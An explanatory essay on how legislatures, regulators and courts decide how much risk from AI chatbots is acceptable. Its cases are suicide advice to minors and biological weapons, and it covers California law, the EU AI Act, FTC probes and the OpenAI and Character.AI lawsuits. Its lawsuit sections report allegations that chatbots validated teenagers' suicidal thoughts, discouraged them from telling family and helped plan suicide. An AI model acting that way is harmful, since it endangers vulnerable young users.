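The law also requires companies to act when they determine that a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm. Lecher reported that companies would have to alert parents, but Eichen and Leong, who are lawyers, describe a choice between notifying a linked parent and giving the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. The choice matters to a teenager who is afraid of their parents. It also affects how sensitive a detector the company can reasonably use, because a false alarm does much less harm if it shows a child a phone number than if it alarms a family.

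SB 243's extra protections for minors applied only when a company knew that a user was a minor, and the law firm Epstein Becker Green noted that the law did not specify how to find out. Adam's Law closes this gap by requiring companies either to determine each user's age or to treat everyone as a child. Phones and app stores will pass on an age bracket for many users. For the rest, companies will have to follow California's rules for social media, and under the draft of those rules, a user's own statement of age is not enough.

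New York's AI companion law requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Courts have more room to judge a weak detector under the "reasonable efforts" standard than under a duty only to maintain a protocol, but a company still can't look up what detection rate would be enough.

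### Fifty deaths in one incident

California's law on catastrophes is much more precise about severity. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a biological or similar weapon, commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

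If a chatbot contributed to 500 separate suicides, they would fall outside this definition even if the evidence were certain, because each death would be a separate incident and none would involve a weapon or the other listed conduct. An attack that killed 51 people would qualify. California treats the two harms under separate laws, so officials don't have to compare them or explain why only one law states a number of victims.

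SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A company therefore can't excuse its chatbot by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same information. But a biologist might find every fact in a model's answer in some textbook and still benefit from having the model choose the relevant ones and spot a mistake. If such tailored help counts as "information" that is already available, much of the uplift in the trials could fall outside the law.

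The law specifies how likely a harm must be only by calling the risk "material". Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which gives their voluntary limits legal force. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a company covered by the law dropped its thresholds, as xAI did between its draft and final frameworks, it would now have to explain why.

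Under this arrangement, a company with a vague framework faces less legal risk than one with a strict framework, because a breach of the vague one is harder to prove. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered. The law also requires a state department to recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model" and of the companies covered, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk.

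In September 2026, Newsom signed two more measures on outside checks. According to the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026), the state must write rules for independent organisations that evaluate AI safety risks and create a registry of auditors who are financially independent of the companies they audit. These measures make risk assessment more independent. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own limit, but can conclude that the limit was too high only by comparing it with one set by someone else.

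New York came closer to setting a limit on risk. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The bill was also narrower than California's SB 53 because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The rewrite removed the ban on releasing such models, which was the only provision under which a court might eventually have decided how much risk was too much.

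### Criteria that companies write for the EU

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks to things such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. It doesn't set a limit on the probability or severity of harm from these models.

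The EU's Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Under its chapter on safety and security, a company does the following:

1. It identifies the systemic risks from its model. It must always include four: chemical, biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.
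2. It defines measurable levels for each of the four, usually in terms of what the model can do, and justifies its criteria for deciding whether the risk is acceptable.
3. It compares its test results with those criteria and leaves a safety margin for errors and later changes.
4. It goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must strengthen the safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model.

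The company writes the criteria and applies them, much as it does under its own framework. But the European Commission can demand information, test the model, order the company to reduce a systemic risk, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore reject a company's criteria as too lax, although the Act sets no numerical limit.

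The Code does not clearly cover suicide advice. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically influencing large populations or important decision-makers, so a chatbot that went along with one teenager's despair would not qualify. A provider should also consider other risks to public health, but the provider itself decides whether suicide among its users is a systemic risk.

The Act's list of banned practices fits better. It prohibits AI systems that exploit someone's vulnerability due to age in a way that materially distorts their behaviour and is "reasonably likely" to cause significant harm. A chatbot that encouraged a child to self-harm might fall under this ban even if its maker never intended it. How likely the harm is depends on whether a court looks at one conversation or all of them, because a failure that is very unlikely in any one conversation can be almost certain to occur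 at least once in a million.

Other countries' rules also cover self-harm without stating an acceptable rate of harm. Codes that Australia's eSafety Commissioner registered in 2025 require providers of companion chatbots to protect children from content that promotes suicide and self-harm. Britain's Online Safety Act covers such content too, but Parliament wrote it for search engines and services on which users share material, so it left out some chatbots. In February 2026 the British government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

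China's internet regulator proposed the strictest rule in a December 2025 draft. It would have required a person to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact whenever a user stated an intention to die by suicide. At a service the size of ChatGPT, which has about 1.2 million such users a week by OpenAI's estimate, spending 20 minutes on each would take 400,000 hours a week, or 10,000 full-time staff. A smaller service might manage this, but a large one would have a strong reason to make its detector less sensitive. The regulator could prevent that only by also limiting how many crises the detector may miss.

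### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no federal equivalent of these laws. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a prominent proposal, would have set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depended on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares a revised version with two other major bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

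The three proposals differ in when the government would decide how much danger is too much. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a company might learn the limit only when the government tried to block its model. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Eighteen months before December 2026, Anthropic had just released Opus 4, its first model for which it couldn't rule out dangerous help with biological weapons.

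The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it encourages suicide or self-harm. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation in September 2026.

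A legal standard based on knowledge can put companies that test their chatbots at a disadvantage. A company that ran 30,000 test conversations and found three bad replies would know that its chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm, while a company that never tested could say it did not know. The recklessness wording reduces the second company's advantage but may not remove it. A failure-rate threshold would protect the first company if its rate was below the limit.

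#### What counts as unfair

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act without a new statute. It can act against a practice as unfair if the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This is closer to a full test of acceptable risk than anything in the state laws, because it covers likelihood, severity and benefit together. It doesn't set a numerical threshold either, but the FTC can consider a small harm to many people substantial.

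A suicidal 14-year-old can hardly be expected to avoid the harm, so most of the argument would be about how large the harm is and how much chatbots benefit people. Both sides would lack evidence, since nobody has measured how many deaths chatbots cause or prevent.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they measured and limited the effects of companion chatbots on children. Fortune (2025) reported the inquiry alongside lawsuits alleging that chatbots had coached young users to take their own lives. A second investigation began in summer 2026. In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony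 from Anthropic executives (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

If the FTC reached a settlement with one company on terms such as yearly tests with simulated teenagers and a maximum failure rate, other companies would probably treat that rate as the standard. The agency's staff and one company's lawyers would then have set a limit for the whole industry without a public consultation.

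### Approval before sale

Apart from the MONITOR Act, most of these measures let a company release a chatbot first and answer for it later. Tegmark wants to reverse the order. He set out the idea most fully in a 2025 debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. His proposal follows the regulation of medicines:

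1. The law names outcomes that society won't accept, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons.
2. The company tests its product and estimates how often each harm occurs and how large the benefits are. It chooses its own methods and safeguards.
3. Experts with no financial interest in the company compare the harms with the benefits.
4. They approve the product if it is a net benefit to the public. A company that can't make its case has to come back when it can.

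Companies would then compete to meet the standard first. Tegmark says leading AI companies spend around 1% of their budgets on safety, while drug companies spend far more on trials and safety because they can't sell a product without them.

The proposal combines an absolute ban on certain outcomes with a net benefit test, which allows a harm if the benefits are large enough. Righetti's central estimate is that certain AI skills would cause 12,000 added deaths a year without safeguards. If the same skills also saved 20,000 lives through medical research, the model would pass the net benefit test but violate the ban. Tegmark said in the debate that companies would have to show that harms were "small enough to be acceptable", which leaves his experts to decide what level is acceptable.

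#### What happened with thalidomide

Tegmark supported his case with thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness. He wrongly said that it caused over 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. The United States never approved thalidomide for morning sickness, and around 10,000 babies were affected worldwide, most of them in Europe. The FDA identified 17 affected births in the United States, where a manufacturer had given samples to doctors, although the true number may be higher.

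The real history supports Tegmark's argument better than his version does. When the manufacturer applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey found the safety data inadequate. She kept asking for more, first because of reports of nerve damage in adults and then because of concerns about safety in pregnancy. Nobody had yet connected the drug with limb defects, but the FDA could keep it off the market because the company had to supply evidence that it was safe.

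But the FDA found out what it had prevented only because other countries had sold the drug. A company usually releases a chatbot in many countries at about the same time, so a cautious regulator couldn't count on learning from a less cautious one. If every country delayed the chatbot, none would learn from its wider use.

#### Ball's objections

Ball accepts that drugs need testing before people take them, but thinks the analogy with AI is poor. He argues that aviation regulators make a manufacturer show that particular parts, such as turbine blades, meet particular standards, rather than prove that the plane won't crash. He asks what the maker of a chatbot would have to show, since a product that general has no finite list of things to prove.

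A company can make a statement about a single harm that is as specific as a standard for a turbine blade. For example, it could state that fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations with suicidal minors contain a forbidden reply, and 30,000 test conversations could support that claim. Ball's objection is much stronger against a certificate that the chatbot is safe in general.

He expects that no agency would keep to a short list for long. The incumbents he has in mind are the many established businesses and professions that AI threatens, rather than AI companies. They could use the agency to block useful products by calling lost jobs a harm. For example, therapists' associations that helped decide whether a chatbot could talk to depressed teenagers might sincerely worry about safety and also stand to lose clients.

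California's laws offer some support for his prediction that lists grow. SB 243 mainly addressed suicide and self-harm, with a few protections against sexual content and deception. Less than a year later, Adam's Law required assessments of physical, financial and severe psychological harm, intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. Each addition may be sensible, but together they make it harder to say what a company has to show.

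Ball also objects that approval locks today's assumptions into law. The FDA's trials measure average effects in large groups, so they are poorly suited to a treatment designed for one person's cancer. He would rather let standards develop from experience and have courts deal with harms in the meantime. For biological weapons, Ball, who worked on screening policy in government, prefers to regulate physical steps such as ordering DNA. He concedes that lawsuits are a poor answer to a pandemic, since the damages could exceed the company's assets.

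Tegmark replied that learning from mistakes worked for cars and fire but fails when even one mistake is too many. If a bad chatbot conversation leads to a teenager's death, regulators can learn from it and change the rules before most such deaths happen. They might not get a second chance with an engineered epidemic. By this reasoning, the case for requiring approval before sale is stronger for biological weapons, even though suicide advice is easier to test.

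### When approval works

In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, examines what the agency's system depends on. He defines approval regulation as compulsory experiments combined with a veto. The regulator uses the results to decide whether a company may sell the product, so a licence that requires only a form and a fee doesn't qualify.

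The table takes the main conditions that Carpenter identifies for medicines and applies them to the two chatbot harms.

| Condition | Medicines | Suicide advice to minors | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | One molecule | An update can change the replies | An update, or an outsider's modification, can change what the model can do |
| A company that answers for it | The firm that applies for approval | The developer, or a firm that builds a companion app on its model | The developer, unless anyone can download the model |
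| Known harms with measurable probabilities | Mostly, as with liver damage | Yes for bad replies, hardly at all for deaths | The harm is known, but its probability rests on forecasts |
| Experiments that the regulator can observe | Registered clinical trials | Feasible, with simulated users and audits | Feasible, but partly secret |
| Few enough companies to supervise | Yes | Doubtful, as there are many companion apps | Yes for the most advanced models |

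Defining the product is difficult. If the definition is too broad, the agency has to review thousands of minor variants and may miss the dangerous one. If it is too narrow, a company or an outsider can cheaply modify an approved model and avoid review. The definition also affects the statistics, because in a drug trial, thousands of patients' results can be combined only if they all took the same drug.

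Carpenter's deepest concern is about harms that nobody has listed. When harms can't happen together, the chance of any of them is the sum of their separate chances:

P(A₁ or A₂ or A₃ …) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …

An agency that wants to estimate total risk has to account for every kind of harm. Medicine took a century or more to get regulators to where they know most of what can go wrong with a drug and can estimate how likely it is. For AI, Carpenter thinks that imagining new kinds of failure may matter at least as much as estimating the chance of familiar ones. This supports Ball's doubts about a general certificate of safety, but not doubts about a limit on one named harm, which requires estimating only that harm.

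Some features of the AI industry suit an approval system well. Drug companies have a strong reason to be honest with the FDA because their future profits depend on products it has not yet approved. The same incentive should apply to AI companies, which release new products even more often. Training the most advanced models is also expensive enough to keep the number of developers small, although Carpenter warns that cheaper methods could change this.

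He considers the reply that testing an AI model is more like a stress test than a drug trial. In a stress test, regulators check whether a bank would survive a crisis. He answers that he knows of no financial regulator that requires a stress test before a product's release. Bank supervision also takes a lot of people. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

#### Updates and partial approval

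Frequent updates would be the hardest problem for an agency that approves chatbots. A trial needs about 13,000 teenagers to detect a 10% rise in serious suicidal thoughts, and the trial in the earlier example takes a year. A company that made six substantial updates a year would need about 78,000 participants to test them all, and each version would be replaced before its trial ended.

Delaying an update for review can also harm users. A six-month review of OpenAI's update to GPT-5, which improved its answers in difficult self-harm conversations, would have left suicidal users with the worse version during that time. The agency could let companies release safety improvements at once and review them afterwards, but companies would then have a reason to describe every update as a safety improvement. The agency could limit this by requiring a quick test of each such update against the previous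 version, with the same simulated users, before release.

Carpenter argues that a government can try parts of the system without committing to an "FDA for AI", and that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields. A legislature could start by requiring approval only for chatbots offered to minors. Adults would keep access during a review, and the agency would need to judge only a short list of harms. The law could set a maximum failure rate, unlike California's vetoed bill, which would have excluded any chatbot capable of failing.

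For biological weapons risks, a legislature could require agency approval only for models that cross a capability threshold, which would limit the agency's work to a few developers. A model that anyone can download would need approval before its developer published it, because the agency could not recall the copies afterward.

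## Limits set by courts after the harm

In the United States, a family can sue a chatbot company after a death, even if no legislature or agency has set a limit. A jury may then decide whether the company should have done more to prevent the death. In doing so, the jury judges how much risk was acceptable, although it doesn't have to give a figure.

### How a court decides without a number

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand turned this into a formula in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while nobody was aboard. A defendant is negligent if it leaves out a precaution when

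B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would remove only part of the risk, the right-hand side is the harm it would probably have prevented.

Suppose a safeguard would cost a chatbot company $50 million a year and prevent five deaths. American agencies use values of around $13 million per death prevented when they assess safety rules. At that value, the safeguard is worth $65 million a year, so the company should have adopted it. If it prevented only three deaths, it would be worth $39 million, and the company could leave it out. Jurors rarely see this formula. The judge usually asks them what a reasonably careful company would have done, and the damages they award a family may be far from $13 million.

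The formula limits only the deaths that a company could have prevented cheaply, not the total number. A company would not be negligent if its chatbot contributed to 100 deaths a year and every remaining safeguard cost $20 million per death prevented, but it would be negligent if its chatbot contributed to a single death that it could have prevented for $1 million. Britain's ALARP rule is stricter. It sets an upper limit on risk, and it would probably require the company to buy the $50 million safeguard even if that prevented only three deaths.

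A safeguard can also do harm. If the one in the example made the chatbot turn away teenagers it would have helped, and two of them died, it would prevent a net three deaths instead of five. Leaving it out would then no longer be negligent. To apply the formula properly, a jury would need estimates of both the deaths prevented and the deaths caused, which regulators don't have either.

A family can win a product liability case without proving that the company was careless. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's Supreme Court set out two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that this is one of the Raine family's arguments against OpenAI. The second test weighs the design's risks against its benefits, taking into account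 whether a safer design was feasible, its cost and its drawbacks. Under this test, once a family shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. Many other states make the family prove that a safer design existed.

The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI already had technology to block users who asked for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). If true, this is good evidence that blocking was feasible. It is less clear that blocking would have been a safer design, because refusals can also do harm.

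### The lawsuits as of December 2026

Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after long and intimate conversations with the company's companion chatbots. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and rejected the free-speech argument at that early stage (Psychiatric Times, 2026). The judge also let claims about the app's design proceed under product liability law. These rulings did not decide whether the chatbots had caused Setzer's death, and the parties settled in January 2026 before a jury considered the question.

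Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), says the complaint alleges that GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The Raines are suing for wrongful death, defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive business practices.

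OpenAI answered that Adam's own misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). The company pointed to its terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's consent and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm. It also said that the chatbot had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The argument from the terms of use looks weak, since manufacturers generally have to design for foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI could foresee that teenagers would ignore the terms. The referrals are better evidence for OpenAI, but they also suggest that ChatGPT repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation.

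In February 2026 a judge joined the Raines' case with 11 others against OpenAI and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over (San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026)). OpenAI supported joining the cases and the Raines opposed it. In July the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect at least 50 suits, and by December 33 had been coordinated. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. The court does not appear to have set a trial date.

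In one of the newer cases, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, sued in October. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) allege that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew a healthy boy into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. They also allege that when he later expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. He died six months after OpenAI reported large improvements in ChatGPT's answers about suicide, so his case may involve a newer model than GPT-4o, the model in the Raines' complaint.

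OpenAI's main legal defence in the coordinated cases is that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If the court agrees, the families cannot rely on product liability law and will have to prove that OpenAI was careless. The families reply that OpenAI, like a manufacturer, made design decisions, such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety.

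Google faces similar claims. A suit reported in November in Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot helped a 13-year-old girl plan suicide.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day as the Habib family. They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. The complaints also cite the age rating of 12 or 13 and over that the company claimed for its app (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state that sues over a false claim of safety generally doesn't have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death, which avoids the hardest part of the families' cases. But Florida had already sued in June, so nine state courts could now reach different conclusions about the same product.

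### What juries see and what they miss

A family's lawyers can demand internal emails, question executives under oath and read a user's entire history with the chatbot, while California's suicide prevention office will receive a yearly count of referrals. If the allegations about Habib are right, the harm began in conversations about philosophy, before he had said anything about suicide. A test that counts forbidden replies to users who have already shown suicidal intent would miss those conversations. American suicide counts would also leave out his death, because he died in Lebanon.

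However, juries see only the worst outcomes. Nobody sues over a suicide that a chatbot prevented, and a family would struggle to sue over a refusal because the transcript would contain almost nothing from the chatbot. A company that wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has more reason to reduce bad answers than to reduce refusals, even if refusals lead to as many deaths.

Juries can also miss harm that is spread across many users. Suppose 10 million teenagers use a chatbot that raises their suicide rate by 10%, from 1,000 deaths a year to 1,100. The chatbot is responsible for 100 deaths, but the chance that it caused any particular one of the 1,100 is 1 in 11. A family has to show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the death, so it needs evidence specific to its case, such as a transcript in which the chatbot encourages suicide. If the chatbot did its harm by making lonely teenagers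 slightly lonelier, the company could win every case. A jury that reads an appalling transcript might also make the opposite mistake and blame the chatbot for a death that would have happened anyway.

### Settlements and insurance

A family that settles is paid sooner and avoids a trial, but the settlement sets no legal precedent. Garcia's case could have produced the first verdict on how a companion chatbot should treat a suicidal teenager. Because the terms were private, other developers learned only that Character.AI had chosen to settle.

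Suits over social media and children's mental health are further along than those over chatbots, and they show how often companies can settle before a verdict. Courts with many similar suits try a few first, as test cases, to see how juries respond. YouTube confidentially settled one a month before its trial (Patton, 2026, *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial*). In the autumn, Meta settled during jury selection for the second Los Angeles test trial, which left Snap as the only defendant (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). Snap then settled with two plaintiffs, and the trial did not go ahead.

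Companies can also choose which cases to settle. The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in 1974 that defendants who are sued often have an advantage over people who sue once, because they can pay to end the cases they might lose and fight the ones likely to produce a favourable rule. A chatbot company could settle with the families with the most damning transcripts and go to trial where the evidence of causation is weak. The precedents would then make chatbots look safer than the full set of cases would. Settlements with states are more useful as standards because states usually publish the terms, which can include product requirements.

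Insurers could turn private payments into something closer to a standard. If a company's chatbot led to ten successful claims a year at $5 million each, an insurer would want at least $50 million a year in premiums, and might offer a discount for a lower failure rate in independent tests. The company would then have a financial reason to improve the chatbot before another death. But insurers need data on past claims to set premiums, and in late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. An insurer that offered cover would also be choosing an acceptable failure rate in a private contract, based on its own losses, which don't include deaths that never lead to a claim.

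A company may also be unable to pay. Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Investors had valued it at more than $1 billion in 2023. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company and makes people with unpaid claims share what remains with its other creditors. The claims against Character.AI concerned individual users, and a biological attack could produce claims thousands of times larger.

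### Letting standards grow out of lawsuits

Dean Ball, who opposes an approval agency for AI, thinks the courts should come first. In his debate with Tegmark, published by Shapira, he says the United States usually regulates a technology after people have built it, used it widely, and in some cases been hurt by it. In his account, courts hear the injury cases, companies and others gradually agree on standards based on what went wrong, and governments then write those standards into law. Ball expects this to take a decade or more for AI. He thinks officials who write standards without that experience tend to produce unrealistic and burdensome ones. He also expects chatbot companies to lose at least some of the injury cases against them.

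Suicide advice fits this account fairly well. The harm is visible, the claims are small enough for large companies to pay, and a court can learn from one case before the next. OpenAI published its plans for better safeguards on the day the Raines sued, which suggests that lawsuits can influence a company, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the suit prompted the plans. But courts decide cases more slowly than companies change their products. More than a year after the Raines sued, their case had no verdict and OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o from its app.

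Ball's standard is also more lenient than ordinary negligence. He says companies should be free to release new technology as long as they don't behave with "reckless disregard or gross negligence". Leaving out a $50 million safeguard that would save lives valued at $65 million is negligent under Hand's formula, but a jury might well decide it isn't reckless. If courts followed Ball, companies could leave out many safeguards that are worth their cost.

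#### Harms too large to compensate

Ball accepts that risks such as pandemics are a classic case for public policy beyond liability. In his example, damages of $100 trillion would bankrupt OpenAI and still leave the victims mostly uncompensated.

The company's limited assets also weaken its reason to prevent the attack. Suppose a company worth $500 billion releases a model that creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. At $13 million per death, the loss would be $13 trillion, so the expected harm is $1.3 billion a year. The company can lose no more than its $500 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $50 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $200 million a year would therefore cost the company at least four times its own expected loss, even though it would prevent $1.3 billion a year in expected harm.

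Courts would also struggle to say what care was reasonable. In the earlier example of a chatbot that helps attackers, the same assumptions gave a median of 10 added deaths a year and an average of about 190. At $13 million per death, safeguards would be worth up to $130 million a year using the median and almost $2.5 billion using the average. A jury would have to choose between these figures after an attack, when any precaution the company had left out would look obvious. Before an attack, there would normally be no injured person to sue.

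The nearest existing cases involve chatbot users who harmed other people. OpenAI is asking a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Families of victims of a 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI's staff identified the attacker as a threat eight months earlier and that its leaders overruled a recommendation to tell the police. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not alert the police. A developer that had published an assessment saying its model could significantly help attackers would find it hard to call a biological attack unforeseeable.

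In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk the company took. Companies would also have to carry insurance. If a model helped with a failed attack that injured three people, for instance, the company would pay for those injuries and for the risk that thousands would die. This would give companies a reason to act before a catastrophe. But it requires a near miss, which may never happen, and an estimate of how likely the catastrophe was. The Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed ten times the compensation, which is far too little to reflect a risk to millions when an attack injured only three.

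Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power, because no insurer would cover the worst possible accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators must buy private insurance, and since 1975 they have also had to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. The insurance and the fund now provide about $16 billion together, which is roughly the legal cap on operators' liability. A similar fund for AI developers could compensate the victims of a small biological attack, since $16 billion would cover about 1,200 deaths at $13 million per death.

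## What entitles anyone to decide: experts, elected bodies and the public

Congress decided how much money nuclear operators must have ready for the victims of an accident. A jury may decide how careful OpenAI should have been with a suicidal teenager, and Anthropic's managers will decide when its filters are good enough for it to release a new model. Each of these decision-makers can set a level of risk for other people, who may reasonably ask what gives it the right to do so. A decision-maker is legitimate if the people bound by its decisions have good reason to accept its right to make them, even when they would have chosen a different level of risk.

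### Where a right to decide could come from

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished government by the people from government for the people. Under the first, a decision is legitimate because the people it binds authorised it, usually by electing whoever made it. Under the second, it is legitimate because it serves them well. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt added a third basis for legitimacy, the quality of the decision-making process, which includes whether officials hear the people affected, give reasons and answer for mistakes.

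A chatbot company that sets its own limit has little authorisation from the people it puts at risk. Adult users agree to its terms, but Dutta Roy (2026) points out in *We Need Political Philosophy for Mental Health Chatbots* that a 14-year-old who clicks through them consents only in form. People killed in an epidemic that the chatbot helped someone cause might never have used it. The company also decides mostly in private. Its best claim is that it gets good results, because it knows the product and can act quickly.

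The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a careful version of the argument from results in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Roughly, an authority is legitimate for people who would act better on their own reasons by following its instructions than by relying on their own judgement. A patient who follows a pharmacist's advice on doses is a simple example. By this reasoning, an expert agency could set limits for chatbots without a vote if those limits protected people better than their own choices would.

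David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better doesn't by itself give someone authority over others. This matters most where people disagree about what "better" means. Experts can estimate, more or less accurately, how many teenagers a chatbot harms, but they have no special knowledge of whether the lives it saves should offset the deaths it causes.

Deciding whose authorisation counts is difficult. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that if everyone a decision might affect should have a say, almost everyone in the world would have a vote on almost everything. That sounds absurd for most decisions, but less so for decisions about epidemic risk, because an epidemic could affect almost everyone.

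### Whether experts can settle the question

In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and two colleagues argued that people choose between options, each with its own risks, costs and benefits, rather than accepting a risk on its own. Suppose a chatbot contributes to ten deaths a year. That might be acceptable if the only alternative, refusing to talk about suicide, led to fifteen deaths. It would be much harder to accept if a cheap safeguard could cut the number to two.

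Choosing among options requires facts about each one and a view of what matters, so the choice can't be purely technical. Whoever draws up the list of options also has a lot of influence over the choice. Fischhoff and colleagues compared three ways of choosing: relying on professionals' judgement, using formal methods such as cost-benefit analysis, and copying levels of risk that society has tolerated before. They found that none was adequate alone.

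Their argument is a problem for any fixed threshold, since ten deaths can be too many one year and tolerable the next if the alternatives change. But a company that judges every release against the options it lists can usually find a worse one. A fixed limit makes it harder to justify a release this way. A duty to keep reducing the risk below the limit, as in Britain's ALARP rule, partly answers the objection.

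#### Dread, consent and cost-benefit analysis

Slovic's research explains why the public and experts often rank risks differently. In a study he described in *Science* in 1987, members of the League of Women Voters and college students both ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed estimates of yearly deaths. The other groups didn't think nuclear power killed many people in a normal year, but they also considered whether a risk was involuntary, uncontrollable, unfamiliar or potentially catastrophic.

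An engineered epidemic has all of these features. Suicide is familiar and kills one person at a time, but a suicidal child has little control over a chatbot's replies and can't meaningfully consent to the risk. Slovic thought the public's concerns contained wisdom as well as error, and that experts who counted only deaths left out things that legitimately matter.

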